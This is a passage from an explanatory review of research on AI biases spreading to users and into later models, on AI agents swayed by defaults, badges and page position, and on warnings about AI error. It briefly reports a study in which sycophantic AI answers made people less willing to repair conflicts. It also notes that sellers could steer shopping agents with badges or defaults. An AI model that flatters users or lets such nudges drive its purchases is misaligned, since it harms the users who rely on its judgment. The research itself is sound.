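Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first. A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows what might happen if developers did this repeatedly. Suppose that people have a bias of 3 points when left alone. Each new model multiplies the bias in its training data by a, and people who use the model move a fraction w of the way from their own bias to the model's. Then

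people's next bias = (1 − w) × 3 + w × a × people's current bias

Here a is 5, as in the experiment with faces. The model's bias can't exceed 50 points, because at that level it already answers "more sad" every time.

| Round | People, w = 0.1 | Model, w = 0.1 | People, w = 0.4 | Model, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 21.0 | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 50.0 |
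| 3 | 5.1 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 50.0 |
| Eventually | 5.4 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 50.0 |

When w × a is below 1, each increase is smaller than the last, and people's bias settles at 3 × (1 − w) / (1 − w × a). When w × a is above 1, the bias grows until the model reaches its limit.

In the experiment with faces, people moved about 40% of the way to the network's bias on average. But they saw its answers hundreds of times in a row. The calculation also uses only training data from people like them, and data from people who had never used the model would reduce w. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 percentage points. Their estimates moved only about 8% of the way to the algorithm's bias, or 20% in a longer version of the experiment.

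The amplification also depends on the training data. When the training answers were consistent, a was 1, and at that value people's bias stays at 3 points however much they trust the model. Consistent answers can therefore stop the bias from growing without removing the original bias.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues state that biases already compound from one generation of models to the next. They cite several studies in which newer models had stronger social biases. But changes in model size or training methods could also explain that trend, and the paper cites no measurement that tracks a bias from a model to its users and into the next model.

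### Errors that outlast the assistant

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI assistant's error after they stop using it. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A supposed AI gave the right answer for every type of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light, which it always got wrong. The researchers wrote its answers themselves, so this experiment, like the one with moving dots, is about AI influence in general rather than human-like bias.

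In one experiment, people using the assistant misjudged 35% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers removed the assistant, the rates were 18% and 5%. The former users also carried the error over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. They classified 58% of these in the direction of the assistant's mistake, compared with 43% for the others.

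In a further experiment, participants worked both with and without the assistant, in different orders. Those who started with the assistant misjudged 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% afterwards without it. Those who started alone misjudged 7%, then 37% once they had the assistant, so doing the task well by themselves first did not protect them. Noticing errors was not enough either, since 81% of participants said they had spotted some in the AI's advice.

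People may have learned a new rule for telling the samples apart, or they may have been slow to start looking carefully again. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but they tested unassisted performance only within the same short session. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long their effect lasts.

None of these experiments tested whether people become more prone to a bias such as anchoring or omission bias after using a language model that has it. The closest evidence is about sycophancy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that a 2026 study in *Science* found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

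### Accepting or catching a wrong suggestion

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions too, modelling the errors on those of real language models. They varied three things at random:

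- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75.

They then scored the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a clear difference. This differs from the experiments on algorithm aversion, but people in those experiments had seen the true results, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves that a suggestion was wrong.

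People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work of entering corrections is therefore mainly a problem where missing an error does more harm than a false alarm.

People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The comparison was not randomised, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read, and Beck and colleagues knew the attitudes of only 1,230 participants. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

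In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the tissue samples again to test the effect of such warnings. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the assistant always got wrong.

| Experiment and information given | With the assistant | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
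| 2: none | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 3: none | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the assistant | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups always made fewer errors, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The second experiment found a reliable overall difference. In the first, the "20% wrong" warning reliably reduced errors only in the second half of the assisted phase. In the third, warned and unwarned users did not differ reliably in either phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still prevented people from continuing to make the error without the assistant, because in that phase only the unwarned users did reliably worse than people who had never had it. This inference is indirect, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned users doesn't support it.

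### Agents that choose on someone's behalf

When an AI agent buys something for a user, its bias can affect the result without changing the user's mind. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested how eight models respond to nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer choices without removing any option. The models played a game that people had played in an earlier study. Players choose a basket of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. In some rounds, the game offers the basket with the most prizes as the default.

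| Player | Average points without a default | With a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned the same average with the default, which suggests that they accepted it almost every time. This was profitable because the default was usually a good basket, but the same habit would be expensive if a seller chose the default. The models were still sensitive to nudges when asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play.

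Shopping is a more realistic test. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between pairs of similar products in a simulated online shop. The researchers changed the order, prices and ratings, and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" When thirty people made the same kind of choice, order changed their probability of choosing a product by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the added messages by 9.9. The effects on the models were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points.

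Not all of this behavior is bias. The user had stated no preferences, so an agent that always takes the cheaper of two similar products may be doing what most users want. An expert recommendation can be informative. The order in which the agent opens two pages is the clearest example of something that should not affect its choice.

The effects may also be large because models choose more consistently than people. Suppose that being first adds 0.2 to a product's value for both a person and a model. Under Boltzmann rationality, where a higher β means less random choices, a person with a β of 1 chooses the first of two otherwise equal products 55% of the time, and a model with a β of 20 chooses it 98% of the time. Even if this explains the difference, a seller could exploit the agent just as easily.

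*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how a product's position on a page of search results affects whether an AI agent chooses it. In August 2025, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 1.4. In September, the top row multiplied the odds by 1.9, and an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied them by about 9. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the top row's multiplier to 1.5. Telling it to prioritise price as well eliminated the top row's advantage and reduced the badge's multiplier to 1.3. Users may therefore get better results by telling the agent what matters to them than by only warning it about a bias.

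There is less evidence on negotiation. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, had agents negotiate over the resources of a simulated mobile network. Agents that started from fixed proposals stayed too close to them. Randomising the starting points doubled the energy savings, to as much as 25%, while keeping delay within its limits. This resembles anchoring, but because the designers supplied the fixed proposals, it doesn't show that the agents acquired the bias from human text. The study also didn't compare the agents with human negotiators.

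### Why copies of one model err together

If 100 people estimate a quantity, some will guess too high and others too low, and averaging removes much of the error. How much depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here n is the number of estimates and σ is the typical size of one error. If σ is 10 and the errors are unrelated, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1. With a correlation of 1, it is typically off by 10, the same as a single estimate.

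Human errors cancel only partly, because people share biases. If the same anchor raises everyone's estimate by 5, it also raises the average by 5. People do differ in how strongly they react and in what they have just seen, but copies of one model that read the same page with the same instructions will usually make the same choice.

If 1,000 shoppers each have a 10% chance of buying an overpriced product and decide independently, about 100 will buy it. If 1,000 copies of one agent decide identically, there is a 90% chance that none will buy it and a 10% chance that all will. The expected number of purchases is the same, but a seller who finds a badge or default that sways the agent can sell to the whole group at once.

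In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) argue that agents may make similar choices even when they use different companies' models, because the models learn from overlapping text and have similar designs. They cite early evidence that agents concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares. Information about individual users or more random sampling could make agents' choices more varied.

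Shared errors are also harder to detect. Beck and colleagues point out that researchers often judge the quality of checked data by whether two reviewers agree. If both reviewers saw the same wrong suggestion, they may agree only because it influenced them both.

### When a machine corrects its user

People can also learn from a machine that is better than they are. In the experiment with moving dots, some participants worked with an algorithm that was always right. The average error in their estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and in a longer version it fell by 3.6 points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so their own judgment had improved. They also believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

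This is good evidence that correction is possible, but the algorithm was perfect because the researchers had given it the answers. Developers can't supply the answer when the question is which candidate to hire. Language models are most promising for correcting people's biases on problems with checkable answers. For example, reasoning models follow expected value more closely than people do, and many models are better than people at explaining away. But the experiments that found these strengths did not test whether using such models improves people's own reasoning.

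If w is 0.4 in the feedback calculation, an unbiased model would reduce people's bias from 3 points to 1.8, and a model with an opposite bias of 3 points would reduce it to 0.6. But the second model would also give an unbiased user a bias of 1.2 points in the model's direction. Kraishan's results may suggest that some newer models have biases opposite to human ones. Such models could therefore help some users and mislead others.

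Correction also requires people to accept advice that contradicts them. In Beck and colleagues' study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its wrong suggestions but also rejected more of its right ones, so encouraging general distrust of AI would lose some of the benefit of its correct advice.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Some of these experiments used commercial models or images from a widely used generator, but all took place under artificial conditions. The shopping agents didn't spend real money. The tissue samples were so easy to judge that people working alone made few mistakes, and most participants were students or online volunteers, not doctors.

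Vicente and Matute cite one observation from practice, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A case study of one group can't rule out other reasons for the change, and adopting a model's criteria is harmful only if they are worse than the ones they replace.

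A hospital could test this by recording clinicians' decisions before it introduces an assistant, then regularly having them judge some cases without it. Tracing a bias into the next model would require help from AI companies. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask them to keep old models available, disclose their data sources and give outside researchers copies of models from each stage of training.
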